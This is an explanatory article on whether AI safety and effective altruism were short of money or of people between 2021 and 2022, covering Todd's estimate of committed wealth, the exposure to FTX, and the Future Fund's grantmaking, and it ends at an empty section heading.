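# Money and talent as bottlenecks in AI safety, 2021 to 2023: the funding overhang and its reversal

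## What does it mean for a field to be short of money or short of people?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, especially harm that very capable future systems might do to humanity as a whole. The field has been small for most of its existence, and a handful of wealthy donors have paid for much of it. In 2021 and 2022, many people close to those donors believed the field had more money than it could spend well and was short only of people. One of its largest funding sources collapsed in November 2022, and by mid-2023 grantmakers were turning away projects they wanted to support.

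### The field and its donors around 2021

Headcounts depend heavily on who counts as working on AI safety. Stephen McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, collected earlier figures of about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. He then counted organization by organization and estimated about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in policy and strategy for 2022. Part of that increase is growth, and part probably comes from including more groups (one commenter thought the policy figure should be nearer 55). Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, averaged three methods and got 400 people, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. For 2021, a few hundred at most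 is about as precise as anyone can be. The 80,000 Hours problem profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, against billions spent on making AI more capable.

Much of the $50 million came from people connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), co-founder Benjamin Todd tallied the movement's giving for 2019. Roughly $120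 million a year went to protecting the long-run future and building the movement itself, and Todd guessed that all donors other than Open Philanthropy together supplied about $30 million of it.

Three other funders matter here. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, many to individual AI safety researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away money in rounds, chiefly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It expected to distribute $8 million to $12 million in late 2021, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange. Its main founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he would donate most of his fortune, and its foundation opened a grantmaker called the Future Fund in February 2022.

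Because the field had so few donors, its budget moved with the prices of a few assets. Tallinn's giving rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, and *Timeline of AI safety* links the increase mostly to the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

### What one more dollar or one more person adds

The marginal value of a resource is the good that one more unit of it does, given everything already in place. For example, a hypothetical field might have ten good projects, each needing one person for a year and $100,000 to pay that person. The best project adds 20 units of progress, the next adds 18, and so on down to 2.

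If the donors have money for six projects, they fund the best six and get 90 units. Another $100,000 pays for the seventh project, which adds 8. Another capable person with a project worth 14 adds only 4 to the field's total, because the donors must drop the project worth 10 to fund it.

If the same donors have money for twenty projects, all ten go ahead and $1 million is left over. Another $100,000 would add to that surplus, where it still has some value, say 1 unit, because the donors can save it for a better year or use it to raise pay. The newcomer with the project worth 14 units displaces nobody. Paying the newcomer's salary from the surplus gives up 1 unit, so the field gains 13.

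With money for six projects, the field is funding-constrained, meaning an extra dollar adds much more useful work than it would if money were plentiful. With money for twenty, it is talent-constrained, meaning an extra suitable person adds much more than the money needed to employ them. The change from one condition to the other is gradual.

| Donors have money for | One more $100,000 adds | One more person adds, after pay | Exchange rate |
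|---|---|---|---|
| 6 projects | 8 | 4 | $50,000 |
| 7 projects | 6 | 6 | $100,000 |
| 8 projects | 4 | 8 | $200,000 |
| 9 projects | 2 | 10 | $500,000 |
| 10 projects | 1 | 12 | $1.2 million |
| 20 projects | 1 | 13 | $1.3 million |

The last column shows the exchange rate between money and labor, which is the value of one more year of a researcher's work divided by the value of one more dollar. It is the donation that would help the field as much as the extra researcher would. When the budget grows by two-thirds, from six projects to ten, the exchange rate grows 24-fold, even though the extra researcher and their project stay the same. The invented numbers exaggerate this effect because the projects fall off steeply in quality. In a field whose tenth-best project was nearly as good as its best, the rate would change much less.

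The bottom rows also depend on a guess about what idle money is worth. If $100,000 in the pile were worth half a unit, the exchange rate with money for twenty would be $2.7 million. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, points out that donors mostly hold surplus money for a later year, and that it will matter again if the field runs short. Anyone who quotes a very high exchange rate is therefore also predicting that the field is unlikely to run short.

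Cotton-Barratt adds that when capable people outnumber the available salaries, extra money increases employment proportionally more than output, because the best people would have found funding anyway. In the example, the seventh grant adds 17% to the headcount and 9% to the work done. Max Clarke commented on Cotton-Barratt's post that donors hire only people above some level of quality, which the example leaves implicit in the word "good", and that adding people below that level changes nothing. So a field can have a shortage of people and many rejected applicants at the same time.

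A field can also contain both kinds of shortage. The EA Forum wiki entry *Talent vs. funding constraints* describes two organizations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for twelve months without finding anyone suitable to hire. The other has under $1 million, just covers its costs, and cannot afford to hire the good applicants who write to it. A statement about the whole field averages over the two. Todd made a related point, that shortage is a matter of degree, in *Let's stop saying funding overhang* (2022), where he preferred to speak of a funding bar that rises and falls.

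### The exchange rate and the salary

The salary is $100,000 in every row of the table. A salary is what an employer pays to get someone to do the job, and it need not match what the work is worth to the field. Jeff Kaufman's *Funding Constraints for EA Orgs* (2017) gives each person their own exchange rate, the yearly donation that would do as much expected good as their direct work. Kaufman suggested $50,000 for someone adequate at the work and $500,000 for someone very good. The figure could be well below zero for someone bad at it, since poor work can do damage.

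Raising pay often fails to close the gap between what a researcher is worth to a field and what the field pays, even when those figures are $1.3 million and $100,000. Todd's *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (80,000 Hours, 2018) gives several reasons. Searching and training take time whatever the pay, and people who chose the work for its purpose respond weakly to money. A higher offer to one recruit can also mean raises for existing staff. If an employer has ten staff on $100,000 and must offer an eleventh 10% more, raising everyone's pay to be fair brings the total extra cost to $210,000 a year.

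Kaufman was more hopeful about money. His impression in 2017 was that salary was a common reason people in the movement took well-paid jobs elsewhere and donated, and he expected organizations to find more ways of turning money into useful work as they got used to having it. Each new way makes the next dollar worth more, which lowers the exchange rate.

### Why anyone needs to add money and labor

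People who choose between problems want to know how much effort each one already receives. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the usual reason, which is that people take the best opportunities first, so an extra person or dollar tends to do less in a crowded area. Applying this reasoning requires a single measure of effort that covers both dollars and people. The framework's scoring table treats $10 million a year as equivalent to 100 full-time staff, or $100,000 per person. For problems that receive both, it recommends scoring by whichever input is larger.

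That shortcut works for global health, where Todd's figures for 2019 show $185 million from EA donors and only 133 highly engaged members of the movement. It fails for AI safety, where neither money nor people was clearly the larger input. Todd counted $40 million and 430 people. He valued the people at $100,000 each, or $43 million, which made $83 million combined. He called the $100,000 a total guess and warned that it "could easily be off by a factor of 10".

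AI safety received about $44 million of effort in 2019 if each person's work is valued at $10,000, and $470 million if it is valued at $1 million. Under the framework, that difference changes the estimated good from an extra person or dollar about tenfold. It can also change which problem appears more neglected. At $100,000 a person, global health received more than twice as much effort as AI safety ($198 million against $83 million), but at $1 million a person, AI safety received about 50% more than global health.

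The same sum has two other weaknesses. Todd got the 430 by applying survey percentages to the movement's highly engaged members, so it probably includes many people whom McAleese would not have called full-time researchers. Grants also paid some of those people, so part of the $40 million was their wages. Adding the full value of their work counts those wages twice, unless the exchange rate is net of pay, as it is in the table above.

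### The argument over talent gaps, 2015 to 2019

Talk of funding and talent constraints grew out of an argument about careers. Around 2012 the effective altruism movement had interested people but hardly any money. Salaries at 80,000 Hours started at about £15,000 a year, as Todd recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020). It therefore made sense to recommend earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. Then Open Philanthropy appeared, with perhaps $8 billion to give away eventually.

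In November 2015, Todd argued in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that the movement's advice had not caught up. He defined a cause as short of a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. AI safety was one of his examples. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Todd knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety researchers but did not think enough good ones existed. He thought higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested. He expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years, since Open Philanthropy planned to multiply its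 grants and he saw no comparable increase coming in the supply of researchers. The campaign against factory farming was an exception, he thought, because its groups had keen volunteers they could not afford to hire.

Surveys seemed to support his view. In 2019, organizations in the movement rated their shortage of talent at 3 out of 5 and their shortage of funding at 1, according to the blog post *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*. But such surveys are biased because they reach organizations that have already found donors and miss researchers and would-be founders whom no donor supported.

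Critics objected to the generality of the claim. *EA doesn't have a talent gap* (2018) broke the question down by cause and found different shortages in each, and a commenter complained that the debate treated a few self-described EA organizations as if they were the whole effort. By November 2018 Todd largely agreed. He wrote that 80,000 Hours had promoted the phrase "talent gap" and that readers had taken it to mean any talented person could easily get a job. In AI safety the scarce people were those with narrow profiles, such as machine learning researchers who understood the alignment problem, or administrators who could run a small nonprofit and knew the field. The narrower the profile, the worse the shortage and the lower any one applicant's chances. A typical hiring round accepted between 1% and 10% of applicants, so an employer that accepted three times as many would still reject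 most of them.

Todd corrected other misreadings too. An organization might lack both money and staff, or it might lack neither and be limited by management instead. A manager might value a recent hire very highly and still not want another hiring round, because hiring is slow and risky. Shortages could also change fast. Some posts that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell which were best. In April 2019 80,000 Hours added a note to the top of the 2015 article saying that the term had caused confusion and that it was better to talk about specific skills.

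The broad comparison of money with people returned within about two years. In July 2021, Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, a total that included the FTX founders' new fortune.

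## Why did people conclude in 2021 that money was no longer the bottleneck?

Todd's $46 billion was wealth that donors intended to give eventually. They were giving about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of it. In the same 80,000 Hours article, Todd estimated that the committed wealth had grown 37% a year since 2015. He also estimated that the movement had about 7,400 active members and that their number had been growing by 10% to 20% a year. He concluded that the movement had a funding overhang, meaning more money available for good projects than people to carry them out, and that the overhang had grown.

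Todd measured wealth rather than grants because wealth limits what a movement can spend over the long run. Donors can have good reasons to give slowly for a while. Their investments may grow, and they need time to learn which projects work and to hire people who can assess grants. But anyone applying for a grant in 2021 depended on the $420 million.

### Where the $46 billion came from

Todd added up seven entries, using public estimates where he could find them and guesses elsewhere. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to commit part of what they earn from selling their companies, and Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a share of their income.

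| Source | $ billion | Todd's working |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's net worth, which Forbes put at $25 billion |
| FTX founders | 16.5 | Bankman-Fried's net worth of $16.2 billion; other founders also planned to donate |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | $100 million a year, at a 4% discount rate |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | Guess |
| Founders Pledge | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion in pledges |
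| Giving What We Can | 0.5 | $2.3 billion in pledges, if 80% of pledgers drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | Guess |
| Total | 46.1 | |

The two largest entries make up 85% of the total, and much of the FTX entry was new. Forbes had put Bankman-Fried's net worth at about $9 billion in April 2021. In July, private investors bought into FTX at a valuation of $18 billion, which added $7.9 billion to the Forbes figure. So about a sixth of the $46 billion was paper wealth added in the month of Todd's estimate.

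Errors in the smaller entries hardly matter. The GiveWell entry seems to be wrong, since $100 million a year forever is worth $2.5 billion at a 4% discount rate and $3.3 billion only at 3%. The Founders Pledge entry used an old figure. David Goldberg of Founders Pledge told Todd that pledges had reached $5.7 billion, which would add $0.6 billion by Todd's method.

Todd said in the 80,000 Hours cross-post on the EA Forum that he had estimated most of the figures off the top of his head and had not checked them with the donors. He thought the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. In an October 2021 talk that became 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said it could be off by a factor of five in either direction. The total could be too low because Todd left out a new donor who planned to give about $100 million a year to protecting the long-run future, and billionaires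 such as Reid Hoffman who seemed sympathetic but had committed nothing.

### Did money really outgrow people?

Todd guessed that committed wealth was about $10 billion in 2015, so it had grown 4.6-fold by 2021. He spread that growth over five years, which gives about 36% a year. Over the six years from 2015 to 2021, it is 29%. FTX did not exist in 2015, and without its entry the 2021 total is $29.6 billion, a threefold increase, or 20% a year over six years and 24% over five. That is close to the top of Todd's range for growth in membership.

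The membership figures come from the movement's 2019 survey. Rethink Priorities' *How many people are there in the EA Community?* estimated that around 40% of highly engaged members had filled it in. Todd explained in his talk that such a response rate can be estimated by counting how many people in a group of known size, such as the staff of one organization, took the survey. About 900 respondents called themselves very engaged, which at a 40% response rate implies roughly 2,300 such people. With a looser definition, Rethink Priorities estimated 6,500 active members, with a 90% interval from 4,700 to 10,000. Todd added 14% for growth in 2020 to reach 7,400.

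That 14% estimate is shaky. About as many people described themselves as engaged in the 2020 survey as in the 2019 one, and the growth appeared only because the estimated response rate was lower. Todd's other methods gave growth rates from 0% to 30%, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that membership had not grown at all in 2020. He also admitted that he had misread the survey. He thought the larger figure covered people who rated their engagement at 4 or 5 out of 5, but it also included those who answered 3. Only about 2,300 had answered 4 or 5 in 2019.

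Grants had grown more slowly than wealth. Todd estimated that the movement gave away $160 million in 2015, so the rise to $420 million was about 21% a year, which he said was roughly in line with growth in the number of people. Open Philanthropy had raised its grants to between $200 million and $300 million a year by 2017, then deliberately held them there to evaluate its work and build up its staff. The FTX founders were still giving only millions a year. The money that had grown faster than the number of people was therefore wealth that donors had not yet given away. Todd expected them to give much of it, because Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to give away everything in their lifetimes, which would mean about $1 billion a year fairly soon. At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median view was that donors should give 3% of their capital each year, which would be about $1.4 billion.

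### The overhang as a yearly surplus

To show how large the overhang might be, Todd compared the income that the donors' capital could produce with the cost of employing the movement's members. He called the numbers "semi-made-up". The calculation is

surplus = (capital × yearly income rate) − (members × share employed × cost per job).

For 2015 he assumed capital of $10 billion and 2,500 members. At an income rate of 2%, the capital yields $200 million a year indefinitely. Employing 30% of the members, or 750 people, at $100,000 each costs $75 million a year, which leaves $125 million. For 2021 he rounded the capital up to $50 billion and assumed 7,500 members. With the same income rate, employment share and salary, income is $1 billion, wages are $225 million, and the surplus is $775 million a year.

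The 2% rate comes from studies of the stock market, which find that an investor can often withdraw 2% to 3% a year from a portfolio of mostly shares without reducing its real value. Todd thought 2% might be far too cautious, since the movement's donors had earned much higher returns than the stock market. He also noted that a career lasts about 30 years, so it might make more sense to spend the capital over 30 years, which would allow 3% to 4% a year.

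The table below changes his assumptions for 2021. The $33 billion rows use his total of $46.1 billion minus 80% of the FTX entry, a fall he warned could easily happen.

| Assumptions | Income ($ million) | Wage bill ($ million) | Surplus ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's figures for 2021 | 1,000 | 225 | 775 |
| Donors spend 4% a year | 2,000 | 225 | 1,775 |
| Donors employ 60% of members | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |
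| Each job costs $200,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |
| Capital is $33 billion | 660 | 225 | 435 |
| $33 billion, 60% employed, $200,000 each | 660 | 900 | −240 |

No single change in the table removes the surplus, but several unfavorable ones together can produce a deficit. With Todd's other figures unchanged, each job would have to cost about $444,000 to use up the money, and employing all 7,500 members at $100,000 each would still leave $250 million.

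The claim that the overhang had grown relative to the size of the movement is much more fragile, because by Todd's own numbers FTX accounts for the whole increase. In the example, income from the capital was 2.7 times the wage bill in 2015 and 4.4 times in 2021. Without FTX, the capital in 2021 was about $30 billion, three times the 2015 figure. The number of members had also tripled, so the income would have been 2.6 times the wage bill, about the same as in 2015.

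The calculation also leaves out everything donors buy besides members' wages, such as mosquito nets and research by academics outside the movement. Todd acknowledged that the surplus was not wasted, because donors could invest it or use it to hire outsiders, but he said the movement would miss some excellent projects that needed people who shared its way of thinking. We can avoid wages altogether by comparing what donors could give with what they did give. If they gave away 2% a year, $46 billion would support about $920 million of grants, and they were making $420 million.

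### The value of members' labor

Todd's other method estimates the dollar value of members' future work. He guessed that a year of a member's work was worth $50,000 to $500,000 to the movement, and that the average member had 20 years of work left after allowing for people who drop out. That makes each member's future work worth $1 million to $10 million, and the total for 7,400 members $7.4 billion to $74 billion. Todd's central figure was around $20 billion. Since the donors had nearly $50 billion, he thought the money was most likely worth more than the labor. In the economy as a whole, by contrast, he believed people's skills were worth more than physical capital.

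Todd's range also allows the opposite conclusion, because labor and money are equal in value if an average year of work is worth about $310,000, which is well within his limits. Counting only the 2,600 or so committed members puts the value of labor at $2.6 billion to $26 billion, well below that of the money. Discounting future work at 4%, the rate Todd used for GiveWell's donors, lowers the value of labor by about a third. But the average member was 29, and Todd thought that most people reach their peak productivity between 40 and 60, which would raise it.

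The harder problem is that the method must first put a dollar value on labor, and the average value depends on a few exceptional people, as Todd acknowledged. Elsewhere in the article he valued a good leader at several million dollars a year. If 370 members, one in twenty, were worth $3 million a year for 20 years, they alone would be worth $22 billion, more than his central estimate for all members. Comparing totals also doesn't show what one more dollar or one more person would add. Todd's other method, the yearly surplus, is better evidence that money was plentiful because it relies on salaries, which anyone can check.

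### How much of the surplus belonged to AI safety?

All these figures cover the whole movement, but Todd claimed an overhang only for longtermist causes, which aim to protect the long-run future and include AI safety, and for building the movement itself. He thought it was less obvious in global health. When a reader of the 80,000 Hours article pointed out that charities could still buy many more mosquito nets, he agreed that global poverty was the cause most short of money. Cash transfers to poor people could absorb billions of dollars, though less cost-effectively.

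He did not split the $46 billion by cause, though he had the impression that longtermist money had grown faster than money for global health. Another commenter complained that people often quoted Open Philanthropy's $22 billion as if all of it were for longtermist work. Alexander Berger, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, expected about half, or $11 billion, to go there. The FTX founders were also focusing on longtermist causes. If Berger was right and all of the founders' $16.5 billion went there too, the two donors had nearly $28 billion for longtermist work, about 60% of it from FTX.

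Spending 2% of $28 billion a year supports about $555 million of grants. By Todd's count for 2019, longtermist causes and movement building were receiving roughly $120 million a year. Without FTX, the capital supports about $225 million a year, which shrinks the gap from $435 million to about $105 million. AI safety was much more exposed to FTX than the movement as a whole was.

Todd's tally for 2019, which values each person's labor at $100,000, shows no surplus of money in AI safety, and he called the field "balanced" in his 80,000 Hours article. Participants at a 2020 meeting of people from the movement's organizations wanted AI to receive more money and more labor. They wanted it to have 28% of the movement's combined total, and Todd estimated that it was receiving 13%.

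His case for a shortage of people in AI safety had more to do with how hard it was to hire. Biosecurity already had a conventional profession, so donors could pay people outside the movement to do the work. AI safety had no such profession, and donors had taken longer to spend money there. In the October 80,000 Hours talk, he compared AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) with movement building, and he thought both needed people who cared about the ideas.

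Researchers in the field had a similar impression. In late 2021 the independent researcher John Wentworth published *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a guide for people with strong technical backgrounds. "Nowadays, we have money," he wrote, adding that the Long-Term Future Fund, the field's main grantmaker for such work, complained of having too few good projects to fund. Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 that year. He said a grant application took him about a day and usually got an answer in about a month.

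The Long-Term Future Fund's own reports from a few months earlier suggest that it was short of money. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), its managers said they had a funding gap and had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million to fill it. The next report, *July 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through that fund, and grants of $982,469 to 18 recipients. So in the month when Todd counted $46 billion, the Long-Term Future Fund granted less than $1 million and relied on one wealthy donor.

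The two accounts are compatible. The funding gap was tiny compared with the donors' wealth, and a fund can be short of cash in May and of good applicants in November. But the donors had not put their billions into the funds where researchers applied.

### Which people were scarce

Todd thought the overhang had created a shortage of people who could turn large sums into useful work, rather than a need for more members in general. He wanted researchers who could think of big projects worth funding; founders, managers and research leads who could run those projects; and grantmakers who could judge them. One more good grantmaker or founder could release millions of dollars that donors would otherwise leave invested. He thought such people were worth far more than anyone would pay them.

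Each leader also needs several assistants, engineers or administrators, but donors cannot create those jobs until somebody is leading the work. Todd counted about 40 supporting jobs posted in two months on the 80,000 Hours job board, or perhaps 240 a year, and guessed that 1,000 members of the movement were early in their careers and looking for jobs like these. That is about four people per opening, despite the movement's surplus of money. He told readers to try for the difficult roles and keep a backup plan.

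In AI safety, some people doubted that talent was the main limit. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, an essay from around the same time, argued that the field already had capable people but lacked places to train them, research groups to employ them and grantmakers with the time to assess them. New groups needed founders with a reputation, which people mostly earned inside existing groups, so the number of groups could grow only as fast as existing groups trained people who left to found others. The essay advised established organizations to start growing early, since later growth depended on it.

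A commenter replied that the difficulty was the subject itself, because researchers did not understand the problem well enough to write a textbook, design a training program or divide the work among many people. The commenter thought that spending a lot of money in those conditions would reward whoever looked good to the funders. Someone else answered that a shortage of money has the same effect, since rejected applicants start guessing what grantmakers want to hear.

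Todd's readers also asked why donors with so much money did not simply pay more. He answered that doubling salaries from their 2021 level might increase the supply of talent by only about 10%. In his example, ten staff who each cost $100,000 and produce $1 million of value a year leave a net gain of $9 million. If the employer doubles everyone's pay to attract an eleventh, the net gain falls to $8.8 million. If a 20% raise attracts that person, the net gain rises to $9.7 million. Hiring the eleventh person breaks even at a raise of about 80%.

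The disagreement is mainly about how strongly people respond to pay. Todd's evidence was his impression that salary was a key factor in fewer than 20% of cases when recruits chose between 80,000 Hours and similar organizations. His critics' evidence was also indirect. One argued that if most members were indifferent to money, far more of the movement's well-paid software engineers and consultants would be giving away over half their income. Another said basic economics would predict years of complaints about hiring from organizations that held pay down. Todd conceded that some organizations probably paid too little, but he worried that the public would think badly of charities that paid very well, a drawback that his example leaves out. The critics seem to have the stronger case on modest raises, which Todd's own arithmetic supports if they attract anyone at all.

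### What Todd concluded about earning to give

Bankman-Fried had taken up earning to give after hearing the argument for it in 2012, and Todd called FTX "arguably a huge vindication" of the idea. But he concluded that an additional person earning to give was now less valuable, because the movement already had so much money compared with people. He encouraged readers early in their careers to consider other options first, and those already earning to give to look seriously at switching. Asked whether this applied to someone making $1 million a year, he said yes, unless they expected their income to grow a lot further. He said such a person should spend several months talking to organizations and applying for jobs, if they could do so without risking their current job.

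Todd gave several reasons to keep donating. Smaller donors could find projects that the largest funders missed, since Open Philanthropy often could not pursue small grants to individuals. Donors could also save their money until the overhang shrank, or give to causes such as global health, where funding was scarcer. Earning to give was still the best choice for some people because of personal constraints or unusually high pay. Giving What We Can responded to the $46 billion figure by saying that giving might have become less valuable relative to some careers, but not because the movement had all the funding it needed.

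### Two fortunes that could fall together

Todd warned that the figures were extremely volatile and that FTX could lose 80% of its value in a market crash or if a competitor displaced it. The founders also owned most of the company. If they tried to sell a large part of their stake to make grants, the price would probably crash, so nobody could have withdrawn the full $16.5 billion. Todd also mostly did not account for donors changing their minds, except among Giving What We Can's members.

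Todd also worried that the movement's wealth was concentrated in Facebook and FTX, and more broadly in large American technology companies and cryptocurrency, which could all fall at once. He guessed that Ethereum and FTX shares were about five times as volatile as Facebook shares. FTX and the other cryptocurrency donors held 45% of the money in those three entries, and carried about 80% of the risk if cryptocurrency wealth is counted as five times as risky as Good Ventures' money. Todd therefore advised members with savings to choose investments unlikely to fall at the same time. He thought a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies was fairly likely in the short term, and that it would move the balance "somewhat back towards people".

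The donors' wealth at first became more dependent on FTX. *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*, Ugarte's mid-2022 update of Todd's table, showed that Moskovitz's net worth had dropped considerably and FTX-related giving had grown. The two fortunes still made up more than 80% of the total, which had slipped only to $43 billion and so made the supply of money look stable.

One commenter on Todd's original article worried that readers would remember the headline about abundant funding and forget the warning about cryptocurrency. If the growth turned out not to be real, the commenter feared, they might already have made choices that left the movement with less money. Todd agreed that the risk was worth considering, but he worried more that people would not be ambitious enough. Most of the movement's organizations were built to spend at most tens of millions of dollars a year, and he wanted projects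 that could use more than $100 million.

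## What did AI safety funders do with the new money in 2022?

FTX's founders tried to give on that scale through the Future Fund, which opened on February 28, 2022. The Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion, more than twice what the whole effective altruism movement gave away in 2021. It especially wanted to fund projects that could grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, in areas including AI safety, pandemics, economic growth and the movement itself. Its team was Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy; Leopold Aschenbrenner; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement.

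### How the Future Fund gave money away

Four people could not find and judge that many projects alone, so the fund spent its first year testing ways to use other people's judgment. One was an open call that gave anyone three weeks to apply. The fund set no limit on the size of requests and promised not to micromanage the people it paid, according to the copy of its launch page in Longterm Wiki's *Announcing the Future Fund*.

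The Future Fund also tried regranting, in which it gave outsiders budgets to award. It explained that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The program began with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked each proposed grant mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually replied within 72 hours. In one case, a regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and proposed paying the student to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within a day, before the student had to answer a law firm's job offer.

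The Future Fund's staff also made grants on their own initiative. The table shows the results in its June 2022 update, which covers the fund's first four months.

| Channel | Grants | $ million | AI grants | AI, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Staff | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 |

The fund had advertised decentralized giving, but it gave out more than half the money through 25 ordinary grants chosen by its staff. The largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs effective altruism conferences and supports the movement's student groups.

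Prizes were a small part of the total. The fund put $900,000 into a prize for blogs about effective altruism and longtermism and $100,000 into one for criticism of the movement. In AI safety, it gave $50,000 for a contest to detect neural networks with hidden triggers that change their behavior, and $30,000 for papers on making image-recognition systems harder to fool.

AI received $20 million, or 15% of the $132 million. A later outside estimate of $32 million for AI safety is based on the fund's public database and covers grants up to August, so dividing it by $132 million overstates AI's share. The estimate itself may also be too high, because the fund collapsed before paying everything it had promised.

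About half of the $20 million went to two grants. One gave $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit, to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought hoped to show that people could supervise AI systems by checking the steps of their reasoning. The other was a staff grant of about $5 million. The remaining 74 grants averaged roughly $135,000. They included $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators, and up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and more than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly in AI safety.

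### AI safety spending by the main funders

Open Philanthropy was still the field's largest source of money in 2022. The table uses the $32 million estimate for the Future Fund.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2022, $ million |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 73 |
| Future Fund (February to August) | 32 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 5 |
| Total | 117 |

The Future Fund supplied 27% of this total in about six months. The other funders granted $85 million, still well above the roughly $50 million that the field received in 2020. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different counts and because Open Philanthropy often records a multi-year grant in full in the year it makes the grant. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supplied about 40% of that fund's money in 2022, appear only in that fund's row.

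The funders' grants also differed greatly in size. Over their whole histories, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was $265,000 and the Long-Term Future Fund's was $23,000. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million, about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund spent on all of AI safety that year.

AI companies also paid for safety research. By a rough estimate for 2023, the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Conjecture cost $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

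### MacAskill's case for spending more

Funders gave out the new money much more slowly than it accumulated. William MacAskill (2022) calculated in *EA and the current funding situation* that donors would have to give about $2 billion a year just to spend the returns on their wealth, assuming a 5% return. Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang, another FTX founder, had about $30 billion between them, so their share would be $1.5 billion. MacAskill guessed that the Future Fund would grant $300 million in 2022, but it seems to have granted less. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) put its final total between $150 million and $200 million.

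MacAskill, who worked on the Future Fund but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that the movement had to change what it valued. In 2013, when its main organization worked in the basement of an Oxford estate agent, it made sense to look for the cheapest way of doing good. By 2022, he wrote, projects that could use a lot of money fairly well had become relatively more valuable.

Suppose the least effective grant donors will make produces 1 unit of good per dollar. Compared with spending the same money on such grants, a $1 million project that produces 10 units per dollar does 9 million units more good, and a $100 million project that produces 1.5 units per dollar does 50 million more. If money becomes scarce and the least effective grant produces 2 units per dollar, the small project still does 8 million units more good than the alternative, but the large one does 50 million less. MacAskill's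 advice therefore depended on money staying plentiful until donors had spent it.

In his own example, a funder makes 100 experimental grants of $100,000, and 99 achieve nothing. The other finds a way to spend $100 million 20% more cost-effectively than the funder's least effective grants. The funder has paid $10 million for a gain worth $20 million. The net gain would disappear if only one experiment in 200 worked, or if the funding bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness the funder accepts, rose by 20% before the $100 million was spent.

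MacAskill thought failing to spend was as real a danger as spending badly, and probably more likely. People criticize organizations for their mistakes, but they don't criticize anyone for failing to found an organization that should have existed. Even the Gates Foundation, which had scaled up its giving more than any other, gave away about $6 billion a year, less than half of a 5% return on its donors' assets. He added that capacity is worth building even if donors never need it, because they can decline to use it, while building it from nothing takes years. Donors lose little if the capacity goes unused, but people who changed careers to provide it could lose a lot.

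MacAskill also pointed out that the movement had raised more than $30 billion by spending about $200 million on outreach, a return of 150 to 1. Nearly all of the $30 billion was the FTX fortune, and he said that anyone who doubted that such luck would happen again should use a lower ratio, though still one well above 10 to 1.

He warned that FTX might crash, but he thought the movement should prepare mainly for a future with more money, because the movement would have more impact then. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument. In a crash, each remaining dollar would do more good than before, so money that donors had held back would be most useful in the case he gave less weight.

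### The search for megaprojects

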